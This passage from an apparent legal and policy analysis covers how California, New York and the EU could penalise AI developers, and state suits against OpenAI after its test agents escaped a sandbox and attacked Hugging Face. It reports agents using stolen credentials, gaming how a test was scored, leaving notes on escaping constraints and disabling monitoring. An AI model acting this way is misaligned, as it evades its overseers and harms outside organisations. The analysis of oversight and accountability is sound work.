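The Attorney General's office told Nolan that it couldn't confirm or deny an investigation. As of early December 2026, there appears to have been no penalty or public suit over the complaint. Only the Attorney General can sue for these penalties, so the Midas Project can't take the matter to court itself, and the office doesn't have to explain a decision to do nothing.

The dispute revived in July after the attack on Hugging Face. Critics quoted in *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has...* (Nolan, 2026) said the models had plainly worked alone for days, and asked where the safeguards were. Some also thought the models had reached "Critical", the level at which OpenAI had promised to halt development until it specified adequate safeguards. Johnston agreed, but noted that the definition refers to flaws "of all severity levels", which leaves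 room for argument. OpenAI didn't answer questions about the classification.

The July article described the framework as a voluntary commitment. Since January, that has been wrong for any model above California's threshold, because the state can penalise a large frontier developer for breaking its framework. California sued OpenAI over the attack in November under older, more general laws.

### New York's RAISE Act

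New York's legislature passed a much tougher bill in June 2025. It would have barred developers from releasing a frontier model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, with penalties of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. The amended law drops that prohibition, adopts most of California's approach and cuts the maximum penalties to $1 million and $3 million.

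New York's law still differs from California's in some ways. It gives a large developer 72 hours to report a critical safety incident after determining that one has occurred, while California allows 15 days from discovery. New York is also creating an office within its Department of Financial Services to oversee developers, and large developers will help pay for it. The office can issue regulations, which might allow New York to clarify its rules faster than California can.

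The higher penalty for repeat violations matters most for a company that releases several models a year. If it skipped a promised test on four models and each state proved all four violations, it could owe up to $10 million in New York and $4 million in California, assuming each skipped test counted as one violation. A penalty in one state doesn't rule out a penalty in the other.

### The Commission's powers under the AI Act

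The Commission can act without first going to court. Since August 2, it has been able to demand information from a model's provider, evaluate the model, require the provider to restrict or withdraw it from the EU market, and impose fines (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). Before fining a company, it must share its preliminary findings and let the company reply. A fined company can appeal to the EU's Court of Justice, which can cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

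The 3% limit exceeds €15 million for any company with worldwide turnover above €500 million. A company with turnover of $20 billion, roughly the annual rate OpenAI reported at the end of 2025, could be fined up to $600 million, which is 600 times California's cap for one violation.

The EU's duties also go further. A provider of a model with systemic risk must evaluate it with methods that reflect the state of the art, including documented adversarial testing, in which testers deliberately try to make the model do harm. It must also assess and reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. A developer can therefore break EU law through inadequate testing even if it made no promises about its testing. The "state of the art" standard is demanding but imprecise, and no court has yet ruled on what it requires of an escape test.

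The Commission can act against opaque testing more easily than against weak testing, because it can fine a provider for ignoring a formal request, giving an incomplete or misleading answer, or refusing access to a model, without proving anything about the quality of the tests.

The Commission unit that evaluates models had only 36 staff when the enforcement powers began, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). Brando Benifei, who led the European Parliament's negotiations on the Act, believes the legal powers are sufficient but wants the Commission to give its AI Office more money, expertise and political support.

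### What the code of practice adds

A voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, details the safety duties. Companies that sign it agree to write a safety framework, send the AI Office a report on each model, and test for risks including loss of control. They can then use the code to show that they comply with the Act. Companies that don't sign, such as Meta, have to prove compliance some other way.

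The Commission can still find that a company that signed the code broke the Act, but it must take commitments under the code into account when it sets a fine. Soares (2026) notes in *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* that OpenAI and Anthropic have both signed, and have committed to reassess risks after serious incidents and to add safeguards when a risk is no longer acceptable. Harshvardhan Pandit, a researcher at Trinity College Dublin, suggested to Soares that regulators check whether companies are keeping those commitments. That would bring European enforcement closer to California's fourth trigger, although in Europe developers and officials worked on the commitments together.

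The code also gives signatories five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach and two days to report an incident that seriously disrupts critical infrastructure. Soares writes that Brussels has acknowledged that OpenAI failed to submit a required report on an incident in May, when its models escaped a test and interacted with RubyGems, a public library of software packages.

### The investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic

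In October 2026, the EU's technology commissioner, Henna Virkkunen, announced that the AI Office had begun sending formal requests for information. Constantin (2026) reports in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that the requests covered security (including whether models run in environments they can't break out of), external evaluation and monitoring of how people use models. OpenAI and Anthropic had already handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office found them insufficient, according to a Euronews story that Constantin cites.

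The requests came after Hugging Face was attacked and Anthropic disclosed that a Claude model had gained access to three outside organisations during testing. People who spoke to Bloomberg said that by early December the Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic and might open them that month or in January. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) quotes a spokesperson who would confirm only that the Commission was assessing the companies' replies.

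Timing could limit any fine, because the attack on Hugging Face took place in July and the Commission gained the power to fine only on August 2. The duty to manage risks already applied, but OpenAI could argue that the EU can't punish conduct from before August 2. That argument wouldn't apply if OpenAI's safeguards remained inadequate after that date, or if it gave a misleading answer in October.

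### Whether the research exemption covers internal testing

Lawyers disagree about whether the Act covered these tests. It excludes research, testing and development on a model "prior to" its release on the market, as well as models developed and used solely for scientific research. Gianmarco Gori, a legal researcher in Brussels, told Soares that the Act is product legislation, built around the moment a company puts something on the market. On that view, the Act does not cover a laboratory accident, even if the model attacks a real company.

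The Commission takes a broader view. It told Soares that the duties apply "across the entire lifecycle of the model", beginning with the main training run. That is hard to reconcile with a blanket exemption for everything before release. The two could be consistent if the exemption covers only models that never reach the market and the lifecycle rule covers those that do. A company could then owe duties for tests it ran months before a release, but officials might not know whether the exemption applied until the company decided to release the model.

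The EU AI Act may cover some models that a company never sells. The law firm Weil advises that purely internal use is generally outside the Act, unless the model is essential to a product or service or affects people's rights. A model that writes much of the code for a company's next product might qualify as essential. Pistillo (2025), in *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act*, a memorandum for Apollo Research, sets out four arguments that the Act covers internal use, then tests them against the research exclusions. Andrš (2026), in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*, also warns companies not to assume that an unreleased model is outside the Act.

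The Act's exclusion for testing before release doesn't cover "testing in real world conditions", which the Act defines as testing a system for its intended purpose outside a laboratory. That definition fits the agents' accidental escape poorly, even though it involved a real company, Hugging Face, because OpenAI never intended them to leave the test environment.

The Commission has an easier argument about GPT-5.6 Sol, which ran about 5% of the agents and which OpenAI had just released. If the model was available in the EU by then, the exclusion for testing before release no longer applied to it, and the Commission could ask whether OpenAI had properly assessed its risks. A case limited to those agents would avoid the hardest legal question, but it would be narrower than the public might expect.

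### Veldane's skipped test under each law

Suppose Veldane has worldwide turnover of €2 billion, sells its model in Europe and has signed the code of practice. It released the model in November 2026, two months before its federal contract began, and an engineer reveals the skipped test in September 2027.

If Veldane trained the model with 2 × 10^26 operations, California's Attorney General has a good case. The skipped test and the false line in the system card look like two violations, with a combined maximum penalty of $2 million. Veldane might defend the false line as honest and reasonable, but the manager's email cancelling the test would again be the best evidence against it. That defence wouldn't excuse the skipped test. The third trigger doesn't apply because Veldane had no incident to report.

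If the model took 6 × 10^25 operations to train and Veldane has never trained a larger one, the company isn't a frontier developer and owes California nothing under SB 53, even though the model is just as capable and the test is still missing.

New York's law wasn't in force when Veldane skipped the test and published the system card. The Attorney General could argue that the company continued to make a false statement by leaving the card online after January 1, 2027, but a court might not accept that argument. If Veldane skipped the same test on its next model in spring 2027, New York could seek up to $1 million for that violation.

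The Commission could act at either level of computing power, because both exceed 10^25. It could demand the log of the escape test, and Veldane would have to admit that none existed or risk a separate fine for a misleading answer. The maximum fine would be €60 million. The research exemption wouldn't help much, since Veldane released the model and the test was supposed to inform that release. Veldane could better argue that its other tests met the state of the art, but it would have to explain why its own framework called for the escape test.

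The rival that promised only to "consider" escape risks would owe no penalty in California or New York for skipping the test. The European Commission could still pursue it for failing to evaluate a serious risk, but would have to prove that the state of the art required an escape test. The Commission could use Veldane's framework and others like it as part of that proof.

### Bills in Congress and the future of state penalties

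Congress could end the state penalties by passing a law that preempts, or overrides, SB 53 and the RAISE Act. SB 53 also does not apply where it strictly conflicts with the terms of a federal contract, so a contract that required secrecy about a model's tests might relieve the developer of part of its duty to publish.

Earlier attempts to stop state AI laws have fallen short. In July 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a moratorium on them from a budget bill. That December, the president issued an executive order, which can't repeal a state statute by itself. It directed the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court and told officials to prepare a federal law to override them.

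On October 16, 2026, Politico published a bill that Anthropic had circulated in Congress. It would not require outside evaluators to have a licence, and the government could block a model only by showing a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. Safety advocates called it weaker than the main bill already before Congress, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (October 2026). Anthropic's bill would also override some state laws. Anthropic conceded that the wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it.

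Whether the state penalties survive would depend on the exact wording of the federal law. If Congress overrode only state rules that conflict with federal ones, California could probably still penalise developers for breaking their own frameworks. If it overrode every state law on catastrophic risk from frontier models, California and New York would both lose their penalties, even if the federal law contained no equivalent. Congress would face the same choice with any rival bill that sets national safety duties.

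A federal law could also replace the state penalties with larger ones. The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in September 2025, would require developers to submit their most advanced models to a federal evaluation programme before release. A company that released such a model without complying would owe at least $1 million a day. If the programme had required Veldane's escape test, the ten months between the release and the engineer's report would have cost the company about $300 million.

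California's Office of Emergency Services can accept a federal incident-reporting standard that is at least equivalent to the state's. A developer that chooses to follow the federal standard no longer has to meet California's, but if it breaks the federal standard, it violates SB 53 and the Attorney General can seek the state penalty. A broad federal override of state law would remove the option of seeking that penalty.

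Congress would also need to say what happens to violations that developers have already committed. If it overrode SB 53 in 2028 without preserving older cases, Veldane's lawyers would argue that California could no longer collect a penalty for a test the company skipped in 2026.

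## State lawsuits under consumer protection and nuisance law

If Congress overrode SB 53, California could probably still sue AI developers under the laws it uses against any other business. On November 16, 2026, Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI in San Francisco Superior Court over its agents' attack on Hugging Face, relying on a consumer protection statute and the much older law of public nuisance. Other states had already sued OpenAI that year, mostly over harm to people who use ChatGPT.

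### The attack on Hugging Face

For its July 2026 hacking tests, OpenAI switched off safeguards that stop its released models from carrying out cyberattacks. The agents escaped their closed test environment through a software flaw, reached the internet and attacked Hugging Face for about two and a half days. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reports that the agents used stolen credentials and a previously unknown vulnerability.

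On August 3, the Iowa Attorney General (2026) and attorneys general from 14 other states wrote to OpenAI about the attack. They noted that Hugging Face had counted more than 17,000 hostile actions and that OpenAI's agents had also found logins to four other services. OpenAI learned that its agents were responsible only after Hugging Face had detected the intrusion and reported it to the FBI. The attorneys general wrote that the agents were trying to steal an answer key, but METR later concluded that they were mainly trying to learn how the test was scored.

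The letter also listed warning signs from press reports. One agent had left notes, apparently for later versions of itself, on how to escape OpenAI's internal constraints. In earlier tests, monitoring systems had been found disconnected. A company that had such warnings will struggle to argue that nobody could have foreseen an escape.

The 15 attorneys general told OpenAI to keep its records and to stop this kind of testing until it could show it had the tests under control. Later in August, Alabama issued a subpoena to find out whether OpenAI had broken the state's Deceptive Trade Practices Act, according to the Alabama Attorney General's *Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman* (2026). California served an investigative subpoena at the end of September. Duball notes in *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices*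 that reports of a Federal Trade Commission investigation into OpenAI and other developers surfaced that same week.

### What California alleges and how OpenAI replied

In his complaint, California Attorney General Bonta blames the attack on OpenAI's decisions. He dismisses talk of "rogue" AI as science fiction and calls the attack "entirely foreseeable". He alleges that OpenAI knew its models could be deceptive and destructive but tested them without proper oversight in an environment they could break out of. He also alleges that, in the weeks before the attack, OpenAI ignored or missed signs that agents had already escaped and were misusing other organisations' resources.

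In its complaint, the state also accuses OpenAI of misleading the public by claiming that it ran these experiments under strict control and constant oversight, in sandboxes strong enough to hold the models. The company allegedly failed to follow its own internal policies.

The complaint describes several other intrusions, including one into foreign government databases that held health information. OpenAI told Bonta's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. That figure is hard to interpret without knowing how many of those agents reached anyone else's systems, or what OpenAI counts as losing control. It also depends on how hard OpenAI looked for such events.

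Bonta says OpenAI refused to provide those details. In reply to his subpoenas, it allegedly sent him some public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders. *California sues OpenAI over AI agents' summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026) describes this as an accusation of repeated obstruction. Bonta could have asked a judge to enforce the subpoenas, but suing allows him to demand documents and question witnesses under oath. He will need that evidence because the complaint states its allegations "based on information and belief".

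OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri told Boone that the suit singles out one company for a problem that every major AI lab has identified. He said OpenAI had published technical and independent reports on the attack, strengthened its safeguards and worked constructively with Bonta's office. Pointing to other labs is a weak answer to the charge of deception, because their difficulties don't make OpenAI's statements about its own tests true. It is a better answer to the claim that OpenAI tested carelessly, because if no developer can reliably contain these agents, OpenAI can argue that it did no worse than its competitors. A judge might reply that, in that case, OpenAI shouldn't have run the tests.

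### The two legal grounds

California's Unfair Competition Law bans business practices that are unlawful, unfair or fraudulent. A practice can be fraudulent under this law if it is likely to deceive the public, even if the company didn't intend to. A practice can be unfair even if the company said nothing false, so the state can challenge OpenAI's testing itself as well as what OpenAI said about it. A judge can impose civil penalties and order the company to stop the practice.

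A public nuisance harms the health of a considerable number of people at once or interferes with their use of property. Polluted water is a traditional example. The interference must be substantial and unreasonable. The usual remedy is abatement, an order to remove the nuisance, and the defendant may have to pay for the work. Three paint manufacturers that lost a California nuisance case over lead paint eventually agreed to pay $305 million.

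Bonta also wants OpenAI to give up any profits from its allegedly risky practices. Since 2024, California law has expressly let the attorney general seek this in unfair competition cases. Those profits would be hard to calculate because most of the agents ran on a research model that OpenAI wasn't selling.

### Why a prosecutor might prefer general law to SB 53

In February, when the Midas Project accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53, Nolan (2026) thought the dispute might become the first test of the new law. Nine months later, the first page of Bonta's complaint cites the Unfair Competition Law and the nuisance statute but not SB 53. SB 53 could still be part of the case, because a prosecutor can use a breach of another statute to show that a practice was "unlawful" under the Unfair Competition Law. The allegation that OpenAI broke its internal policies also resembles one of the grounds for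 a penalty under SB 53, though that ground covers only the safety framework.

Under consumer protection and nuisance law, Bonta doesn't have to prove how much computing OpenAI used to train the models or that the attack fits SB 53's narrow definition of a critical safety incident. These laws also let a judge order OpenAI to change how it tests, while SB 53's penalty section provides only for money. And a federal law that overrides state AI rules might leave these general laws in place because they apply to every business, as the failed moratorium of 2025 would have done.

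The drawback is that general law gave OpenAI no specific standard for containing an agent. A developer can at least check what it promised in its own framework under SB 53. Under the Unfair Competition Law, a judge may decide afterward that the precautions were unfairly weak, and the next developer will have to guess how far the ruling applies to different tests.

### How courts count violations

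The Unfair Competition Law allows a penalty of up to $2,500 for each violation. It doesn't define a violation, so the total depends on how the judge counts them. In a 1973 case about encyclopedia salesmen, the California Supreme Court counted one violation for each person who heard the false sales pitch, however many lies that person heard. In a case about misleading price comparisons by the online retailer Overstock, the trial judge counted violations by the day, and the appeal court upheld a penalty of about $6.8 million.

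Courts have imposed the largest penalties by fining companies for each deceptive communication. A judge found that Johnson & Johnson had made 275,195 deceptive communications about its pelvic mesh implants and fined the company $1,250 for each, or about $344 million. In 2022 an appeal court removed 33,565 of these from the count, mostly because the state hadn't proved what sales staff had said in conversation, which reduced the penalty to about $302 million.

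Suppose California sued Veldane over the false line in its system card, which was online for about 300 days before the engineer revealed the skipped test. The figures in the table are based on an assumed 20,000 California readers.

| Way of counting | Violations | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|
| One for the document | 1 | $2,500 |
| One for each day online | 300 | $750,000 |
| One for each reader | 20,000 | $50 million |

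SB 53 would cap the penalty at $1 million if the judge treated the line as one violation. Under the Unfair Competition Law, the penalty could be trivial or far larger. That law would also apply if Veldane had used too little computing power to train its model for SB 53 to cover it. In setting the amount, a judge must consider how serious and persistent the conduct was, whether it was wilful and what the company can afford.

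Counting each incident as a violation would help Bonta very little. If a judge treated 80 losses of control as 80 violations, OpenAI would owe at most $200,000. To get a penalty large enough to matter to OpenAI, the state probably has to prove that OpenAI misled many people.

### Suits over harm to users

Florida sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, on June 1, before the attack. The Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) alleges that OpenAI marketed ChatGPT as safe and trustworthy while the chatbot helped mass shooters, encouraged vulnerable people towards suicide and made children dependent on it. The state relies on its deceptive practices law, public nuisance, negligence and other grounds, and seeks up to $10,000 per violation, according to PPC Land (2026).

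Eight more states filed separate but coordinated suits on October 14: Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that the states mainly accuse OpenAI of making unfounded safety claims about a harmful product, especially to parents. The states also object to how the company collects children's data. OpenAI said it had built protections for children into ChatGPT and would keep improving them, according to the Associated Press' *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'* (2026).

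The states' suits against OpenAI cite the Hugging Face attack and accuse the company of rushing out models without enough safety testing. Iowa has a separate count about OpenAI's tests of autonomous agents. Radar Digital's *Eight U.S. states sue OpenAI over ChatGPT risks* (2026) reports that the states want penalties of up to $50,000 per violation and restrictions on testing advanced models. Texas filed a similar consumer case on October 23.

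| Suit in 2026 | Main subject | Relief sought |
|---|---|---|
| Florida, June 1 | Harm to ChatGPT users | Up to $10,000 per violation, injunction, damages, surrender of profits |
| Eight states, October 14 | Harm to users, especially children; Iowa adds a count on testing agents | Up to $50,000 per violation, limits on testing |
| Texas, October 23 | Safety claims about ChatGPT | Up to $10,000 per violation, outside approval of new models |
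| Private groups, November 12 | Five developers' loss of control over AI | Injunction only |
| California, November 16 | Containment and oversight of agents during tests | Abatement, injunction, civil penalties, surrender of profits |

A state could win a case about ChatGPT's advice to teenagers without proving anything about escape tests, because OpenAI could have run excellent escape tests and still have sold a chatbot that encouraged a user's delusions. Cases about harm to users may well be easier to win, since they have identifiable victims and advertisements that ordinary people saw. Claims about testing cover conduct that customers never see, including work on models that the company may never release.

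### The private suit against five developers

Four advocacy groups, including Public Citizen, sued companies belonging to Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX on November 12. Platkin LLP's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* argues that none of the developers has a realistic plan for controlling its systems. Much of its opening consists of the companies' own warnings, including one in Anthropic's filing for its stock market listing that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident.

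The groups ask only for an injunction because private plaintiffs can't collect civil penalties under the Unfair Competition Law. Unlike Bonta, they must also show that they lost money or property because of the practice, a requirement for private plaintiffs since 2004. The California Supreme Court held in 2023 that an organisation can meet this requirement if it diverts staff time to counter a practice that threatens its mission, as long as it didn't spend that time on the lawsuit.

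Their case is broader than Bonta's and harder to prove against some of the defendants. The complaint opens with four recent incidents besides the Hugging Face attack, including a false tip to the Philadelphia police and access to an Australian government health database. All four involved OpenAI or Anthropic. But OpenAI told Bonta that every major lab has the same problem, which is close to what these groups are trying to prove.

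As of early December 2026, no court appears to have ruled on any of the testing claims. Defendants in California normally have 30 days to respond after receiving a complaint, so OpenAI may not formally answer Bonta's complaint until mid-December or later. The company could also ask the judge to dismiss the case before the two sides exchange evidence.

### Whether OpenAI's assurances were specific enough to be false

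Courts generally don't treat vague praise as deception. If OpenAI had said only that it took safety seriously, Bonta would have little to disprove. "Robust monitoring" is nearly as vague. "Constant oversight" is more useful to the state because it can check logs to see whether anyone was watching. OpenAI's statement that it learned of the attack from Hugging Face could also help the state challenge that claim.

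OpenAI might answer that automated monitors were running throughout. According to Johnson, METR told Congress that many frontier developers rely mainly on other AI systems to watch models during tests. The case could then depend on what readers took "oversight" to mean. Most people would probably expect someone to notice an attack that lasted more than two days, whether a person or a machine was watching. The state's claim would be stronger if OpenAI had promised that a named team would review every alert within an hour.

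When Bonta sues on the state's behalf under the Unfair Competition Law, he needs to show that the assurances were likely to deceive the public, but not that anyone relied on them or lost money. OpenAI can still argue that people choose a chatbot for its answers and price and have never thought about its sandboxes. That argument is fairly convincing for a student using ChatGPT for homework, but weaker for a hospital or a bank, which might care a great deal whether OpenAI can control the agents it tests.

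### Whether a risk of future harm can be a nuisance

California Attorney General Bonta's *It’s the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026), which announced the suit, argues that the public shouldn't have to pay to protect itself from OpenAI's experiments. To prove a public nuisance, Bonta has to show that OpenAI's testing continues to threaten many people, but the attack is over and its main victim was one company. Courts can act against a threatened nuisance before it does harm, but they generally want evidence that the harm is likely.

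The 80 losses of control could supply that evidence. If twenty of them reached outside systems and OpenAI is still running similar tests, another intrusion looks likely, but if nearly all of them ended inside OpenAI's own network, the state has a much weaker case. The judge can't tell which is true without the incident details that OpenAI allegedly withheld. Boone notes that in October, OpenAI reported its internal agents had been able to disable monitoring and suppress its alerts. That helps Bonta because it suggests the problem continued after the attack.

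Lawsuits over opioid painkillers show how differently courts can apply nuisance law to a modern industry. An Oklahoma judge ordered Johnson & Johnson to pay $465 million for its part in the state's opioid crisis, but the Oklahoma Supreme Court reversed the decision in 2021. It refused to extend nuisance law to the making and selling of lawful products, partly because the company had no control over the drugs after selling them.

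That reasoning would help OpenAI more against Florida than against California. In Florida's case, a user acted on what ChatGPT said after OpenAI had released the product. In California's case, OpenAI was running the agents itself, on its own computers, and could have turned them off. It hadn't sold anything to the agents' victims.

Another ruling from 2021 is a bigger problem for Bonta. Several California local governments had sued opioid manufacturers for unfair competition and public nuisance, the same two grounds he uses. An Orange County judge ruled for the companies because the plaintiffs hadn't shown that misleading marketing led to medically inappropriate prescriptions. OpenAI could similarly argue that its assurances about sandboxes didn't cause the attack, because the agents would have escaped whatever it wrote on its website. Bonta's nuisance claim therefore has to rest on how OpenAI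 ran the tests, while the misleading statements support his unfair competition claim.

He can draw on a San Francisco case for that. In 2022 a federal judge held Walgreens liable for a public nuisance because its pharmacies had for years filled suspicious opioid prescriptions without proper checks. The company later agreed to pay the city $230 million. OpenAI allegedly carried on despite repeated warnings, as Walgreens did. But pharmacists had a legal duty to check suspicious prescriptions, and the opioids had visibly damaged the city for years. No comparable rule governs how developers build sandboxes, and the damage from escaped agents has so far been much smaller.

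### Whether a judge could supervise safety testing

If Bonta won and the judge ordered OpenAI to use "adequate safeguards", the two sides would be back in court after the next incident, arguing about what "adequate" means. In 2018 a federal appeal court threw out a similar order because it was too vague to enforce. The Federal Trade Commission had told LabMD, a small medical laboratory, to run a "reasonable" data security programme. That ruling doesn't bind California's courts, but they must also state clearly in an injunction what the defendant has to do.

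The judge could write a narrower order that requires OpenAI, for example, to have outsiders attack the sandbox before each test that removes a model's cyber safeguards, to give a named employee the power to stop the test, and to report every escape to the state within 24 hours. A judge can check compliance with these requirements without deciding how dangerous a model is. The order would need regular revision, though, because next year's agents may be able to escape a sandbox that contains this year's.

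Texas wants a court-appointed expert to approve OpenAI's new models, according to *Texas sues OpenAI for deceiving consumers about safety* (Smalley, 2026). Courts have used technical experts to supervise companies before. After the federal antitrust case against Microsoft, a committee of three experts had access to the company's source code for years to check that it was following the court's judgment. But that committee enforced terms the court had already set. An expert who approves models would have to decide how safe a model must be, which legislators in California and New York declined to do. And if courts in two states appointed experts who disagreed about the same model, OpenAI might have to keep the model out of one state or change it for everyone.

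## How large and how likely a penalty must be to deter

Other developers will compare whatever OpenAI pays California with what they could gain by testing less. Economists usually start such comparisons with a model Gary Becker published in 1968, which gives a minimum size for a penalty. By that measure, California's maximum penalty under SB 53 is far too small to deter the richest developers.

### Becker's model

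In the essay reprinted as *Crime and Punishment* (Becker, 1974), Becker assumes that people break a rule when they expect to do better by breaking it than by keeping it. If breaking the rule brings in Y and the offender pays a penalty f with probability p, the expected benefit is pU(Y − f) + (1 − p)U(Y), where U measures how much the offender values a given sum. For a firm that cares only about its average profit, this simplifies to Y − pf, where pf is the expected penalty. Such a firm complies if the expected penalty is at least as large as the gain, so the penalty must be at least the gain divided by the probability of paying it.

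Suppose a large developer would gain $100 million by skipping a test and releasing its model six weeks early. That gain is less than 2% of six weeks' revenue for a company with annual revenue of $50 billion. If the chance of a sanction is one in five, the penalty must be at least $500 million to offset the gain. At SB 53's cap of $1 million, California's Attorney General would need to prove 500 separate violations to reach that amount. New York would need to prove 168, because its cap is higher for repeat violations. Skipping a test and making a false statement about it probably counts as two violations.

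The chance of a penalty may be lower than one in five. The hypothetical figures given earlier for cases like Veldane's imply a 7.5% chance of a lasting sanction, which would raise the minimum penalty to about $1.3 billion. If a court also made the developer give up its gain, as California wants OpenAI to do, that $100 million would count towards the total.

An expected penalty (the fine multiplied by the chance of being caught) at least as large as the gain should stop the violation altogether. Becker instead aimed to minimise the combined cost of offences, policing and punishment, which makes the penalty depend on the harm. If skipping the test adds a one in 10,000 chance of a disaster costing $1 trillion, the expected harm is $100 million, and with a one in five chance of being caught the penalty is again $500 million. But a developer that stood to gain $300 million would skip the test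 and risk the fine. Nobody can estimate the chance of such a disaster well enough to rely on this calculation. A lawmaker who wants every developer to run the test should base the penalty on the gain, which the company's own launch plans may show.

A firm that cares only about average profit responds to the size of a penalty multiplied by the chance of receiving it. A government could therefore save money by investigating rarely and fining heavily. Becker showed that this fails with offenders who like risk, because they respond more to the chance of punishment than to its size. Founders who have staked everything on building the most powerful AI first may well like risk. The evidence on whether chance or size deters more is mixed. *Certainty of Punishment*, a study of environmental compliance, cites field research on crime that found a larger effect from the chance of punishment, and laboratory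 experiments that found a larger effect from its size.

If the chance of a penalty were one in 100, the fine in the example would have to be $10 billion. Another drawback of such rare, enormous fines is that, with so few frontier developers, years might pass before anyone saw a company pay one.

### The legal maximums compared with OpenAI's revenue

OpenAI's annualised revenue was about $50 billion at the end of November 2026, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited in *OpenAI’s revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2’s disappointing debut* (Forlini, 2026). Annualised figures usually scale a short period's revenue up to a full year. OpenAI declined to explain how it calculates its own, but the figure is good enough for comparing orders of magnitude.

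| Penalty | Amount | Time OpenAI takes to earn it | Largest gain it would deter at a one in five chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53, one violation | $1 million | 10.5 minutes | $200,000 |
| RAISE Act, one repeat violation | $3 million | 32 minutes | $600,000 |
| Unfair Competition Law, 20,000 misled readers | $50 million | 9 hours | $10 million |
| Hawley and Blumenthal's bill, 300 days at $1 million | $300 million | 2 days | $60 million |
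| EU AI Act, 3% of $50 billion | $1.5 billion | 11 days | $300 million |

The European maximum is the only one in the table that would deter a $100 million violation at those odds. But the EU calculates it from the previous financial year's revenue, so it is a smaller share of a fast-growing company's current revenue. A developer that earned $20 billion last year and $50 billion this year would face a maximum of $600 million, or 1.2% of this year's revenue. The Commission would have to impose more than four-fifths of the maximum to reach the $500 million in the example.

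OpenAI could pay even the largest of these fines. A source told Forlini that the company has $130 billion on its balance sheet, and it reportedly expects to burn through $45 billion of cash this year. At that rate, a $1.5 billion fine would equal about 12 days of cash burn. According to Sellers (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big*, Anthropic has already agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a copyright case, and its insurance didn't fully cover the settlement. Anthropic still went public in November despite that expense.

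Whether a government should raise the fine or catch more violators depends on which is less adequate. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) gives an example from Indian data protection. A company can spend 100 million rupees a year on compliance, or save the money and risk a fine of 2.5 billion rupees and a reputational loss of 1 billion. If the combined chance of a breach and a sanction is 15%, the expected cost of not complying is 525 million rupees, about five times the cost of complying. Even at 3%, complying would be cheaper. The book concludes that the fine is large enough and that deterrence depends on the regulator's ability to detect violations.

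California's fines are too small. Two violations could cost the developer in the example $2 million, so even certain punishment would take back only 2% of its gain. Better investigators would not solve this on their own. Adding to the European Commission's small team of evaluators would help much more, because Europe's maximum fine is high.

### Lost contracts and customers

A developer caught skipping a test may lose more than the fine. Suppose the same company pays California $2 million, loses a $100 million federal agreement and loses customers who bring in 1% of its revenue, or $500 million. If the chance of being caught is one in five, the expected loss is a fifth of $602 million, or about $120 million, mostly from lost customers. That exceeds the $100 million gain from skipping the test. But the company also saves the cost of serving the government and those customers. If half the lost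 revenue would have been profit, the expected loss falls to about $60 million, which is too little to deter the developer.

Customers can also leave before a court rules. If evidence surfaces in 30% of cases but only 7.5% of cases end in a sanction, the developer's expected penalty is 30% of its reputational loss plus 7.5% of its fine. Publicity could therefore deter even when enforcement is slow, if customers care about the evidence.

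There is little sign so far that they do. OpenAI told Forlini that its annualised revenue from business customers doubled in the third quarter, when its agents attacked Hugging Face. The Journal blamed the later slowdown partly on the poor reception of a new model, GPT-6.2. OpenAI might have grown faster without the attack, but these results give a competitor no strong reason to fear losing its customers.

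A wider government ban can cost a developer far more than losing the contracts themselves, but Anthropic faced one for keeping its safeguards. *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company's prospectus warned the dispute could cause "significant reputational harm". Developers may conclude from this case that they should avoid displeasing officials, which won't always mean testing more.

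### Harm larger than the developer can pay

A company can't pay more than it owns. In a 1986 article, *The Judgment Proof Problem*, the legal economist Steven Shavell showed that companies that could cause more harm than they could pay for take too little care, because they ignore the excess.

Suppose a developer worth $200 billion has a model with a 1% chance of causing $2 trillion of damage. A new safeguard would cost $3 billion and halve that chance. It would save society $10 billion on average, so it is well worth buying. But the developer's owners can lose only their $200 billion, even if a court awards the full $2 trillion. The safeguard would therefore save them only $1 billion on average, so they would leave it out.

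Insurance could correct some of this. An insurer that had to pay for a disaster would want to see the log of Veldane's escape test before setting a premium, and Veldane would pay for its carelessness every year through its premiums instead of only after a catastrophe. But Anthropic warned in its share registration that even the whole insurance industry might not be able to cover a catastrophic AI incident, and that insurers might lack expertise, as reported in EconoTimes' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Catastrophic AI Losses Could Exceed Insurance Capacity* (2026).

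Insurers are also withdrawing from smaller AI risks. State insurance commissioners had approved more than 80% of insurers' requests to exclude AI-related damage from corporate policies, according to an April 2026 news report cited by CSIS, a Washington think tank, in *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026). CSIS argues that insurers are regulating AI by refusing to cover it when they could set standards for coverage. A business without cover may be more careful about using AI, but it gets no discount for choosing a well-tested model, so the developer gets no reward for testing.

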